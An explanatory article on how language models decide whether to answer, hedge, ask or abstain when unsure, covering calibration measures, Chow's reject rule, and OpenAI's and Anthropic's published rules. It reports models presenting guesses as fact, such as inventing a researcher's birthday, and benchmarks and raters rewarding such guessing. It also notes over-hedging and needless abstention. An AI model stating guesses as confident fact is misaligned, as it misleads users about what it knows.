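# When a language model is unsure: answering, hedging or abstaining

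## What can a model do when it is unsure, and how is the choice scored?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present plausible false statements as fact. Better training removes some of these errors but cannot remove them all, because every model has gaps in its knowledge and some questions have no knowable answer. When a model will probably get a question wrong, it can answer anyway, word its answer cautiously, ask the user what the question meant, or look up the answer. It can also abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because it doesn't know the answer or the question has none.

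Abstaining prevents errors, but a model that abstains whenever it might be wrong also withholds many answers that would have been right. A model that abstains on everything makes no errors but is useless. Engineers faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they built machines to read printed characters and had to decide which unclear characters a machine should reject. Researchers still score language models with the rule that came out of that work.

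### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain. Written out, it is

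$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

for a reply of T tokens, y_1 to y_T. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. A reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has probability 0.45.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the reply is true. If a user asks for the birthplace of an obscure painter, the model assigns probabilities to the names of towns, and the software picks one. The reply is a fluent sentence naming a town, whether the probability was almost all on one town or spread over fifty. A second try may produce a different town. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) treats a set of such repeated replies as showing which answers are plausible under the model, so if the replies differ on the facts, the model is probably unsure of them.

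The product above is the probability of a particular wording, not the probability that the statement is true. The probability of a single answer is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It is Paris", and a long reply gets a lower product than a short one because it has more factors. Confidence can be internal or verbalized, and one can be accurate when the other isn't. Internal confidence is how sure a model is by measures other than its own report, such as token probabilities or agreement across repeated samples. Verbalized confidence is what the model expresses in its answer, as a number ("80% sure") or in words.

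The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two stages in which developers shape these probabilities. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections so that it gets better at predicting text, using enormous quantities of it. This produces a "base model", which post-training refines for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning, the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on an automatic check of the result. A model's readiness to hedge or abstain depends a good deal on post-training, because a developer can include "I don't know" among the examples and choose how to reward it.

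The finished model is usually part of a larger system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, filters and access to the web. A model can look something up only if the system gives it a way to do so.

### Answering, hedging, asking, looking up, abstaining

People have asked Google who the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" is. Merry Clayton sang on the recording, and Lisa Fischer sang the part on tour. A model could answer plainly, "Merry Clayton". It could hedge, which means using wording that conveys less confidence, such as "I think it was Merry Clayton." It could also ask whether the user means the recording or the concerts, search the web, or say that it does not know.

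Each of these replies has a different drawback for the user. If a hedged answer is wrong, the user still gets the error, but with a warning. A clarifying question takes up a turn of the conversation. A search takes time and computing power, and it may return a page that is wrong. Abstention tells the user only that they must look for the answer elsewhere, though knowing that is sometimes very useful.

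*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs a model to ask a clarifying question only if at least two plausible readings of the user's question lead to different answers, each of which the model can reliably give. The model should abstain if it can give no reliable answer under any reading. Otherwise it should answer, even if the wording allows other readings. Whether to ask therefore depends on what the model knows as well as on the question. Suppose the answer is Fischer if the user means the tour, and Clayton under another reading. A model that knows about Clayton but not Fischer gains nothing by asking, since it could not use the reply. The drawback is that a user who meant the tour gets the wrong name, with no sign of doubt.

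Baan and colleagues tested models on AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions, more than half of which have several readings. They compared accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on versions that spelled out the intended reading. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, while that of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, rose from 33.1% to 33.7%. Clearer questions helped the smaller model little because it mostly lacked the facts.

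By default, the six models in that study rarely asked for clarification or abstained. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, report the same of ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. Typically more than 95% of replies contained an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but do not show it. This probably overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, because they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a general tendency to choose that label would account for some of their correct answers. All ten models are also well behind current ones.

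### Abstention, refusal and the reasons for abstaining

A model may reply "I can't help with that" because the request is dangerous or because it doesn't know the answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. In a safety refusal, the model declines a harmful or forbidden request that it may be able to fulfill. In what they call epistemic abstention, the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. A model can be strict about one and careless about the other, for example by refusing every question about explosives but inventing a date of birth for anyone a user names.

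*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used survey of the field, considers abstention from the perspectives of the query, the model's knowledge and human values. It defines a function for each, with values between 0 and 1. The function a(x) measures how far anyone could answer the query x, c(x, y) measures the model's confidence in its candidate response y, and h measures how well the query and response accord with human values. The system abstains completely if any of the three is 0 and answers completely if all are 1. In between, the designer chooses a rule M to combine them, such as a weighted average or a cut-off. Refusals on grounds of harm and refusals to give personal opinions therefore both count as abstention in this survey. The meaning of an "abstention rate" in this literature depends on which definition of abstention a paper uses.

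Without h, the remaining questions are whether the query has an answer and whether this model's answer is likely to be right. Together, these questions cover several different situations.

The simplest cause of uncertainty is missing knowledge. Wen and colleagues give the example of a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German director about whom a model may have seen little text. A search would find the answer. A similar cause is missing evidence, where the user supplies a document that doesn't contain the answer. One test question asks who moved to Hollywood in 2004, but the accompanying passage describes a move to Holyrood, in Edinburgh, so a careless person or model will answer with a name.

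With other questions, the problem is the wording. "What causes the symptoms?" is incomplete, and only the user can say which symptoms are meant. Su and Cardie sort ambiguous questions by what they leave open: the year ("Who was the president?"), which of several people with the same name is meant, the version of a film, the country, or the level of detail. A question can also contain a false premise. If someone asks what year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, no year is correct, and a useful reply points out that he won only one. Lim and colleagues treat false premises as a separate reason to abstain. Wen and colleagues don't list them separately in their table of reasons, but they do count refuting the query as a way of abstaining.

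Finally, some questions can't be answered by anyone, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050, or an arithmetic word problem that omits a quantity needed to solve it.

Researchers often reduce all this to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question, as with ambiguity, and epistemic uncertainty lies in the model's lack of knowledge. Researchers disagree about how a model should respond to each. Baan and colleagues prescribe a clarifying question for aleatoric uncertainty and abstention for epistemic. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prescribe abstention for aleatoric uncertainty and a search or further training for epistemic. Much of the disagreement disappears if the choice depends on who or what could supply the missing information. The model should ask if the user can supply it, search if the web can and the model has access to it, and abstain if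 neither will help or neither is available. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Even after Baan and colleagues let models read ten of their own sampled replies before choosing, the models had trouble deciding between asking and abstaining.

### Measuring confidence

To abstain at the right times, a model or the software around it needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Such an estimate can be good in two ways.

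Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right: of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

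$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The score depends on how the researcher groups answers into confidence bins, and small samples inflate it. For example, with four bins of 25 answers each, at confidences 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average through chance alone.

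Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Its measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is worse than the idea. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half. In symbols, with s for the confidence score, x⁺ for a right answer and x⁻ for a wrong one,

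$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\bigr)$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

The Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, responds to both virtues. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p_i and the outcome o_i, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

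$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

The following example shows how these measures can give different results. A model answers 100 questions in four groups of 25, and its chance of being right on each question is 0.95 in the first group, 0.80 in the second, 0.55 in the third and 0.20 in the fourth. On average it gets 62.5 right. It could report its confidence as the true probability for each question, as its average accuracy of 0.625 for every question, or as 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 for the four groups. These last numbers rank the groups correctly but are much too high overall. The table gives the three measures for answers pooled from many such sets of questions, so that luck has little effect.

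| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (0.95, 0.80, 0.55, 0.20) | 0 | 0.154 | 0.83 |
| Average accuracy (0.625 every time) | 0 | 0.234 | 0.50 |
| Inflated (0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80) | 0.285 | 0.280 | 0.83 |

The model that reports 0.625 every time is perfectly calibrated, because 62.5% of its answers are right. But its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain, since it is the same for every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make this point with a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, and *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) names it as a key limitation of the ECE. The Brier score does distinguish this model from the one that reports its true probabilities. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into parts for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is the credit for sorting questions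 into groups with different success rates. The model that always reports 0.625 gets no such credit, so its score is the full 0.2344 that comes from the uncertainty of the questions. The model that reports its true probabilities gets a credit of 0.0806, which lowers its score to 0.1538.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because it doesn't measure whether the model's confidence scores match how often it is right. But which measure is more useful depends on the decision. If an operator wants the model to answer the half of all questions it is surest about, only the ranking matters, and inflated scores in the same order would work as well as accurate ones. The scores themselves matter when the operator wants the model to answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Developers rarely report either measure in their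 own documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no figure for calibration.

### Coverage and risk

Once a model can abstain, accuracy alone no longer describes it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a pair of functions. One produces an answer, and the other decides whether to release it. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers instead of abstaining, and selective risk is the share of errors among the answers it releases. For N questions and an answering threshold τ, which is the confidence above which the model answers, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) counts them as

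$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{N_\tau}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{W_\tau}{N_\tau}$$

where N_τ is the number of questions on which confidence reaches τ and W_τ is the number of wrong answers among them. As the threshold rises, coverage falls. If confidence discriminates well, risk falls with it. Plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve, and the area under the curve condenses a model's behaviour at all thresholds into a single number, lower being better.

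Over-abstention, or abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly, is harder to count because it requires finding out what the model would have said. Wen and colleagues list a simpler ratio, the share of questions marked answerable by people on which the model abstained. This overstates the loss because it includes questions the model would have got wrong. If the model in the example answers only the questions on which its true chance is at least 0.75, it abstains on 50 of the 100, so the simple ratio is 50%. It would have got 18.75 of those 50 right on average.

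### When answering pays

The threshold itself comes from work on pattern recognition by C. K. Chow, above all *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best possible rule for rejecting doubtful cases and the relation between errors and rejections that results. For question answering the derivation takes three lines. Let a right answer score +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

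$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-k) = p(1+k) - k$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when this quantity is positive, that is, when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

When errors carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is 0, so any guess is worth making. When the penalty k is 1, a mistake cancels one right answer and the threshold is 0.5. Penalties of 3, 4 and 9 give thresholds of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9.

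Other papers write the same rule differently. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, starts from a threshold t and sets the penalty to t/(1−t), which is again 3 when t = 0.75. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1−τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one. These are the same scores multiplied by 1−τ, so the expected gain from answering is p − τ.

The table below shows the rule's average results on the 100 questions for a model that reports its true probabilities. The last four columns show the total score for different penalties.

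| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer everything) | 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 37.5% | 62.5 | 25 | −50 | −275 |
| 0.50 | 75 | 57.5 | 17.5 | 23.3% | 57.5 | 40 | 5 | −100 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 43.75 | 6.25 | 12.5% | 43.75 | 37.5 | 25 | −12.5 |
| 0.90 | 25 | 23.75 | 1.25 | 5% | 23.75 | 22.5 | 20 | 12.5 |

Moving from answering everything to a threshold of 0.75 loses 18.75 right answers and avoids 31.25 wrong ones. Whether this improves the score depends on k, the penalty for each wrong answer. With k = 3, the score rises from −50 to +25. With k = 0, it falls by 18.75 points, so answering everything is better. Many benchmarks set k to 0, so "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. Most of the lost right answers, 13.75 of them, come from the group at 0.55, where the model is right slightly more often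 than not. A user who minds a wrong answer no more than losing a right one would want the model to answer that group, because k is then 1 and the best threshold is 0.5.

The rule works only as well as the probabilities it uses. With k = 3, the model that always reports 0.625 is below the threshold, so it abstains on every question and scores 0. With k = 1, it answers every question and scores 25, while a discriminating model would score 40. The model with inflated confidence clears 0.75 on all 100 questions and scores −50, although it ranks them well. For this reason, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, correct their confidence estimates against past results before applying the threshold.

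Their experiment also shows how a heavy penalty affects a real system's score. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer questions by querying an intensive-care database, and 46% of the answers it delivered were wrong. They scored it with a variant of the rule that also gives +1 for abstaining on a question the database cannot answer. With k = 9, the system averaged −3.02 points per question. A system that refused every question would have averaged +0.03, because a few questions were unanswerable. With k = 1, adding a separate monitor that withheld doubtful answers cut coverage from 84% to 55%, raised accuracy on delivered answers from 54% to 69%, and raised the score from +0.08 to +0.24. With k = 9, the monitor withheld almost every answer, which was the right decision given how often the system erred. If a question has probability ε of being unanswerable, the extra point makes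 abstaining worth ε instead of 0, which raises the threshold for answering slightly, to (k+ε)/(1+k).

For yes-or-no questions, abstaining cannot improve the expected score until the threshold passes one half, because the likelier of two options is right at least half the time. On an open question it can help at lower thresholds, since the best guess at a painter's birthplace, for example, may have only a 5% chance of being right. Jiang proved bounds for the setting in which a program must learn from examples both a yes-or-no classification and when to abstain. In the worst case, the option to abstain reduces the expected shortfall from a perfect score by at most a factor of 2 at a threshold of 0.75 and a factor of 5 at 0.9. For some kinds of classification the reduction approaches that limit as the penalty for errors rises, and for others it stays small however large the penalty becomes.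 These theorems concern an idealised learner and do not predict how much a given chatbot would gain by abstaining. They do show that a heavy penalty for errors does not guarantee that a learner can easily find out which answers to withhold.

Chow's scheme also has only three outcomes, and an unsure model has more than three options. A wrong answer presumably deserves a smaller penalty if it was hedged, and a right one perhaps a smaller reward, but how much smaller depends on what the reader does with the hedge. Wen and colleagues suggest scoring such partial abstentions as a weighted sum of the scores for answering and abstaining, without specifying the weights. The Brier score applies directly if the model states a probability, but for phrases such as "I think" and "it might be", someone must first decide what probability the words stand for.

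## What do AI companies' published rules ask of an unsure model?

The best answering threshold depends on how heavily an error counts, and the company that trains a model has to choose that weight, whether or not it writes the choice down. Some companies publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a Model Spec since May 2024, and Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

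These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI (2025) says in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025 that it trains its models to follow the text, but that the models in use do not yet fully do so. The Spec and the constitution both tell a model to be open about its doubts and warn against hedging too much, but neither states how sure a model must be before it answers.

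### OpenAI's rule on expressing uncertainty

OpenAI's first Model Spec, which Mowshowitz went through item by item in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, listed "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours. By October 2025 the rule had grown into a page of guidance with worked examples. OpenAI tells the model to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The "should" covers a user who would ignore the warning. The model has more reason to express uncertainty when its doubt is greater or when a wrong answer could do more harm, which ranges from slight embarrassment to serious physical injury. Under this rule a model can usually leave out a small doubt about a film's running time, but should mention a doubt about a dose of medicine.

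OpenAI has a separate rule on avoiding errors. When a model isn't confident enough in an answer, it should look for more information with a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. It should leave out a doubtful detail that isn't essential. In an example about the population of Paraguay, the compliant model searches the web and gives an estimate of about 6.97 million, along with the estimate's date. A model that gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as the current population breaks the rule, even though it names its source, because the figure is probably out of date.

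OpenAI suggests that a model abstain with "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" if it has no leading guess, and hedge with "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" if it has one with a "decent likelihood of being wrong". OpenAI doesn't quantify "decent".

OpenAI also wants the model to express its confidence in conversational language, without percentages or confidence intervals, unless a user or developer explicitly asks for them. For uncertain quantities in the world, the model should use round numbers, words such as "about", and sometimes a range. If a user asks how many species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are both acceptable, but "127" is a violation. Avoiding percentages by default keeps replies natural, but a user can't tell whether "I think" means 55% or 90%.

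OpenAI then ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

$$\text{confident right} > \text{hedged right} > \text{no answer} > \text{hedged wrong} > \text{confident wrong}$$

OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer below a confident one, so a model that puts "I think" in front of everything lowers the rank of each right answer it gives. OpenAI adds that the model should not hide doubt because of this ranking. It should try to become more certain, by reasoning further or using tools, and then report any doubt that remains.

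### How the examples apply the rule

Two of the examples use MD5, a procedure that turns any text into a string of 32 characters called a hash. A small change to the text produces a completely different string, so nobody can estimate a hash. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, and OpenAI wants the model to give it without hedging. Adding "If I remember correctly" to the right hash counts as a minor fault. The model won't have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe" is a violation, and giving it with no qualification is a worse one.

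Another example is a hard geometry problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI ranks a correct solution highest. It finds only minor issues with a reply that describes the approaches the model tried, says that they failed and offers to continue. It judges a wrong answer the same way if the model points out which assumption may be wrong. A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is the reply "This question is too hard for me."

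The ranking alone would not produce those marks. It places abstaining above a hedged wrong answer, but here the acceptable abstention gets the same mark as the hedged wrong answer, and the bare abstention gets the same mark as the confident error. In the acceptable abstention, unlike in the bare one, the model tried first and showed its attempts. For OpenAI, then, the value of "I don't know" depends partly on the effort behind it, which a ranking of final outcomes leaves out.

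A model can also fail by being vague. In one example, a user asks why one company wants to acquire another. The compliant reply gives the reasons that reports suggest, adds other possible ones, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. Stating a motive as fact is a violation, and so is replying that it is hard to say and all just speculation. The vague reply may be true, but it leaves out partial evidence that the model had and the user could have used.

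OpenAI has a separate guideline for unclear requests, under which the model weighs the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York, answer, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester. Stopping to ask which city is a violation. When a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, the model should ask which team, unless it remembers that the user supports San Francisco. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should ask for the name of the medication. Replying "I can't answer that" and guessing ibuprofen are both violations. The Rochester and Giants examples probably differ because one Rochester is much more likely to be meant than the others, while a wrong guess about the pill could do real harm.

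### Who can change the rule

OpenAI gives every rule in the Spec one of five levels of authority, which from strongest to weakest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule. Guidelines can be overridden by context alone, so if a user asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even if nobody mentions it. OpenAI puts as many rules as possible at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

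In OpenAI's Model Spec, "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, so instructions or context can override it. It was also a guideline in the February 2025 version, according to the list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The developer of a quiz game could therefore have the model commit to one answer every time, and a user who has shown impatience with caveats might get fewer of them without asking. But the rule "Do not lie", which includes being forthright about knowledge and confidence, has user-level authority. Only an explicit instruction can displace it, so context alone doesn't permit the model to pretend to know something.

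An explicit instruction can lead a model to say it doesn't know something when it does. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer builds a bot named Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep that private. When a user asks whether the bot runs on GPT-4, the compliant reply is that it isn't sure. OpenAI also wants the model to answer as if it did not know when a straight answer would give away protected information, such as explicitly confidential instructions or a recipe for a chemical weapon, though it expects these cases to be extremely rare in normal use. In all these cases the model is refusing to answer, so "I'm not sure" does not always reflect what it knows.

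### The revisions of 2026

OpenAI has since revised the Spec twice in ways that relate to uncertainty. In August 2026 it clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

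OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps the general duty to disclose doubt. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The older rule appeared under the heading "Be honest and transparent", which is now the name of one of the five values, so it would have fit naturally in the new text.

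It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the details. OpenAI adjusted some behavioural defaults and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The advice to write "I think" instead of "70%" could well count as style guidance. Neither the release note nor Newsroom America's summary mentions the ranking of outcomes or the default against percentages, so the October 2025 wording may no longer reflect OpenAI's policy on either.

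There is better evidence about who can change the defaults. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the August and October texts, lists the same five levels of authority in the new version. It also describes two additions that bear on confidence. The first requires the model to distinguish what a user said in earlier conversations from what it inferred, and not to make unfounded claims about what it has stored or forgotten. The second, a root-level rule on human oversight, states that the model's judgement can be wrong even when it is confident, and so does not take precedence over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with guidelines still "weak defaults".

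### Claude's constitution

Anthropic treats uncertainty mainly as a part of honesty. In its January 2026 constitution, it asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, conveying neither more nor less certainty than it has. Claude may openly decline to answer a question, but it should not give a deliberately vague answer to avoid committing itself. Anthropic objects to such vagueness because it can mislead, while OpenAI, in its acquisition example, objects to much the same fault because the vague reply is unhelpful.

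Anthropic also treats needless caveats as a fault and says that too much caution has real drawbacks, even where they are worth accepting. Those passages are mostly about requests that might do harm, but a needless caveat about uncertainty also wastes the reader's time. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it announced fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". It attributed the changes to feedback from users, who had apparently objected both to too much hedging and to too little.

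The companies differ most clearly over a case like Fred's. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, keep the underlying model confidential. Claude may then decline to say which model it is, but it may not deny being Claude. Anthropic's standard of honesty rules out even white lies, so it would presumably also rule out a pretended "I'm not sure".

| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
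|---|---|---|
| When to hedge | When the doubt would or should change what the user does, and more readily when the stakes are high | When a plain answer would convey more confidence than Claude has |
| When to abstain | When the model has no leading guess, usually after trying or looking the matter up | When Claude does not know; it should say so openly and not be vague |
| Percentages | Only if a user or developer explicitly asks | No rule |
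| Who can change the default | Developers and users, explicitly or through context | Operators and users can adjust many defaults, but Anthropic treats honesty as close to absolute |

The first row matters when a model is moderately unsure about something trivial. Suppose a user idly asks which year a film came out, and the model is 70% sure it was 1987. OpenAI's test allows the model to answer "1987", because the doubt wouldn't affect what the user does. Under Anthropic's test, a bare "1987" conveys too much confidence and Claude should add "I think", although the warning against needless caveats favors leaving it out. Both tests are difficult to apply, because the model has to predict what the user will do with the answer under OpenAI's and know how sure it is under Anthropic's.

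Mowshowitz says that, broadly, OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 revision widened this difference. The companies differ less on uncertainty, because OpenAI's rule on it consists largely of considerations for the model to weigh.

### Why the ranking fixes no threshold

OpenAI's ranking is the most exact statement in either document, but it can't settle when a model should abstain, because it gives only the order of the outcomes and not how much better each is than the next. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.9 and no answer 0. A hedged error and a confident error might score −0.2 and −1 on a lenient scale, or −8 and −10 on a strict one. Both scales put the five outcomes in OpenAI's order.

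If a model is 60% sure of its answer, hedging it gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.46 on the lenient scale and 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 8 = −2.66 on the strict scale.

| Choice at 60% confidence | Lenient scale | Strict scale |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidently | 0.20 | −3.40 |
| Answer with a hedge | **0.46** | −2.66 |
| Abstain | 0 | **0** |

The model should hedge on the lenient scale and abstain on the strict one, so two developers could both follow the ranking and train models that respond differently to the same question.

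The general case shows how much the ranking leaves open. Let a hedged right answer score h, a hedged error −b and a confident error −c, where h is between 0 and 1 and c is larger than b. If the model is right with probability p, hedging beats abstaining when hp − b(1−p) is positive, that is, when

$$p > \frac{b}{h+b}$$

and a confident answer beats a hedged one when

$$p > \frac{c-b}{(1-h)+(c-b)}$$

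On the lenient scale these thresholds are about 18% and 89%, so the model should hedge over most of the range. On the strict scale they are about 90% and 95%, so it should hedge only in a narrow band. The ranking requires b to be positive but does not limit its size, so the first threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

On some scales that obey the ranking, hedging is never the best choice. Suppose a right answer scores 1 without a hedge and 0.5 with one, a wrong answer scores −1 without a hedge and −0.9 with one, and abstaining scores 0. A model should then abstain if it is less than 50% sure and answer confidently if it is more than 50% sure. This scale would suit users who lose faith in a right answer when it comes with "I think" but ignore those words when the answer is wrong.

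Under this ranking, as confidence rises, the best choice can move from abstaining to hedging to answering plainly, or directly from abstaining to answering plainly, but it never moves back. Under the rest of OpenAI's rule, higher stakes mean larger values of b and c, and so more abstention. OpenAI leaves the size of the increase to the model, or in practice to whoever designs its training.

### Judgement or a stated threshold

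Companies have good reasons not to publish a single confidence threshold. The same question can carry different stakes. Someone who asks for a footballer's date of birth may be writing a pub quiz or filling in a visa application, and only the context shows which. Abstaining also isn't always worth zero. A hiker bitten by a snake who can reach nobody else is better off hearing that the snake may well be venomous than hearing nothing, even if the model is only 40% sure. A long reply also contains many claims, each with its own probability, and a threshold for the whole reply would fit few of them.

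Both companies also favour judgement more generally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic also prefers cultivating judgement to writing strict rules, though it grants that rules are more predictable and easier to check. A stated confidence threshold would also do little to help an overconfident model.

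If a developer rewards right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently in training, those rewards imply a threshold, by the formula in the previous section. They affect when the model answers even if the published rules don't state the threshold. Stating it would let people outside the company see what the developer chose and argue against it if they think it is wrong.

A threshold would also make the rule easier to test. OpenAI's alignment blog describes how the company grades a model's adherence to the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and a rubric for the case, then scores the response from 1 to 7. OpenAI takes the median of five such scores and converts it to a pass or a fail. This method can catch a wrong hash stated confidently. But a tester can't tell from a single reply whether the model was right to hedge when it was 60% sure, because a model that is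 correctly 60% sure will still be wrong two times in five. If the rule were "answer without a hedge only when more than 85% sure", a tester could collect a thousand unhedged answers and count how many were right.

Worked examples could help, but OpenAI's are mostly extreme cases. The model almost certainly knows the hash of "hello" and almost certainly doesn't know the hash of "gremlin", so nearly any sensible scale gives the same verdicts. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of many examples added in October 2026, saying that their answers are overdetermined and that they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A model and its users would learn much more from an example in which the answer has a 60% chance of being right, worked through once for a pub quiz and once for a prescription.

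A company could combine the two positions by publishing default penalties for a few kinds of situation and leaving the model to judge which kind it is in. It might count an error in casual conversation as cancelling one right answer, and an error about a drug dose as cancelling nine. The model would then need to be more than 50% confident to answer in the first case and more than 90% in the second. It would still have to recognise that a question about grapefruit juice is really about a drug. Developers could change the penalties for their own products, as they can already override OpenAI's guideline, and critics could dispute specific numbers.

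## Why do models guess when they do not know?

Language models still present guesses as facts, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to admit doubt. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

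The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of which appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces a model that makes up answers about facts it has rarely seen, and that developers have little reason to remove the habit afterwards because most benchmarks reward lucky guesses. Other researchers have found that human raters and reward models also encourage guessing by scoring confident answers higher.

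### How pretraining leads to false statements

A model trained only on true text can still produce false text. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the task of producing valid statements with that of judging whether a given statement is valid.

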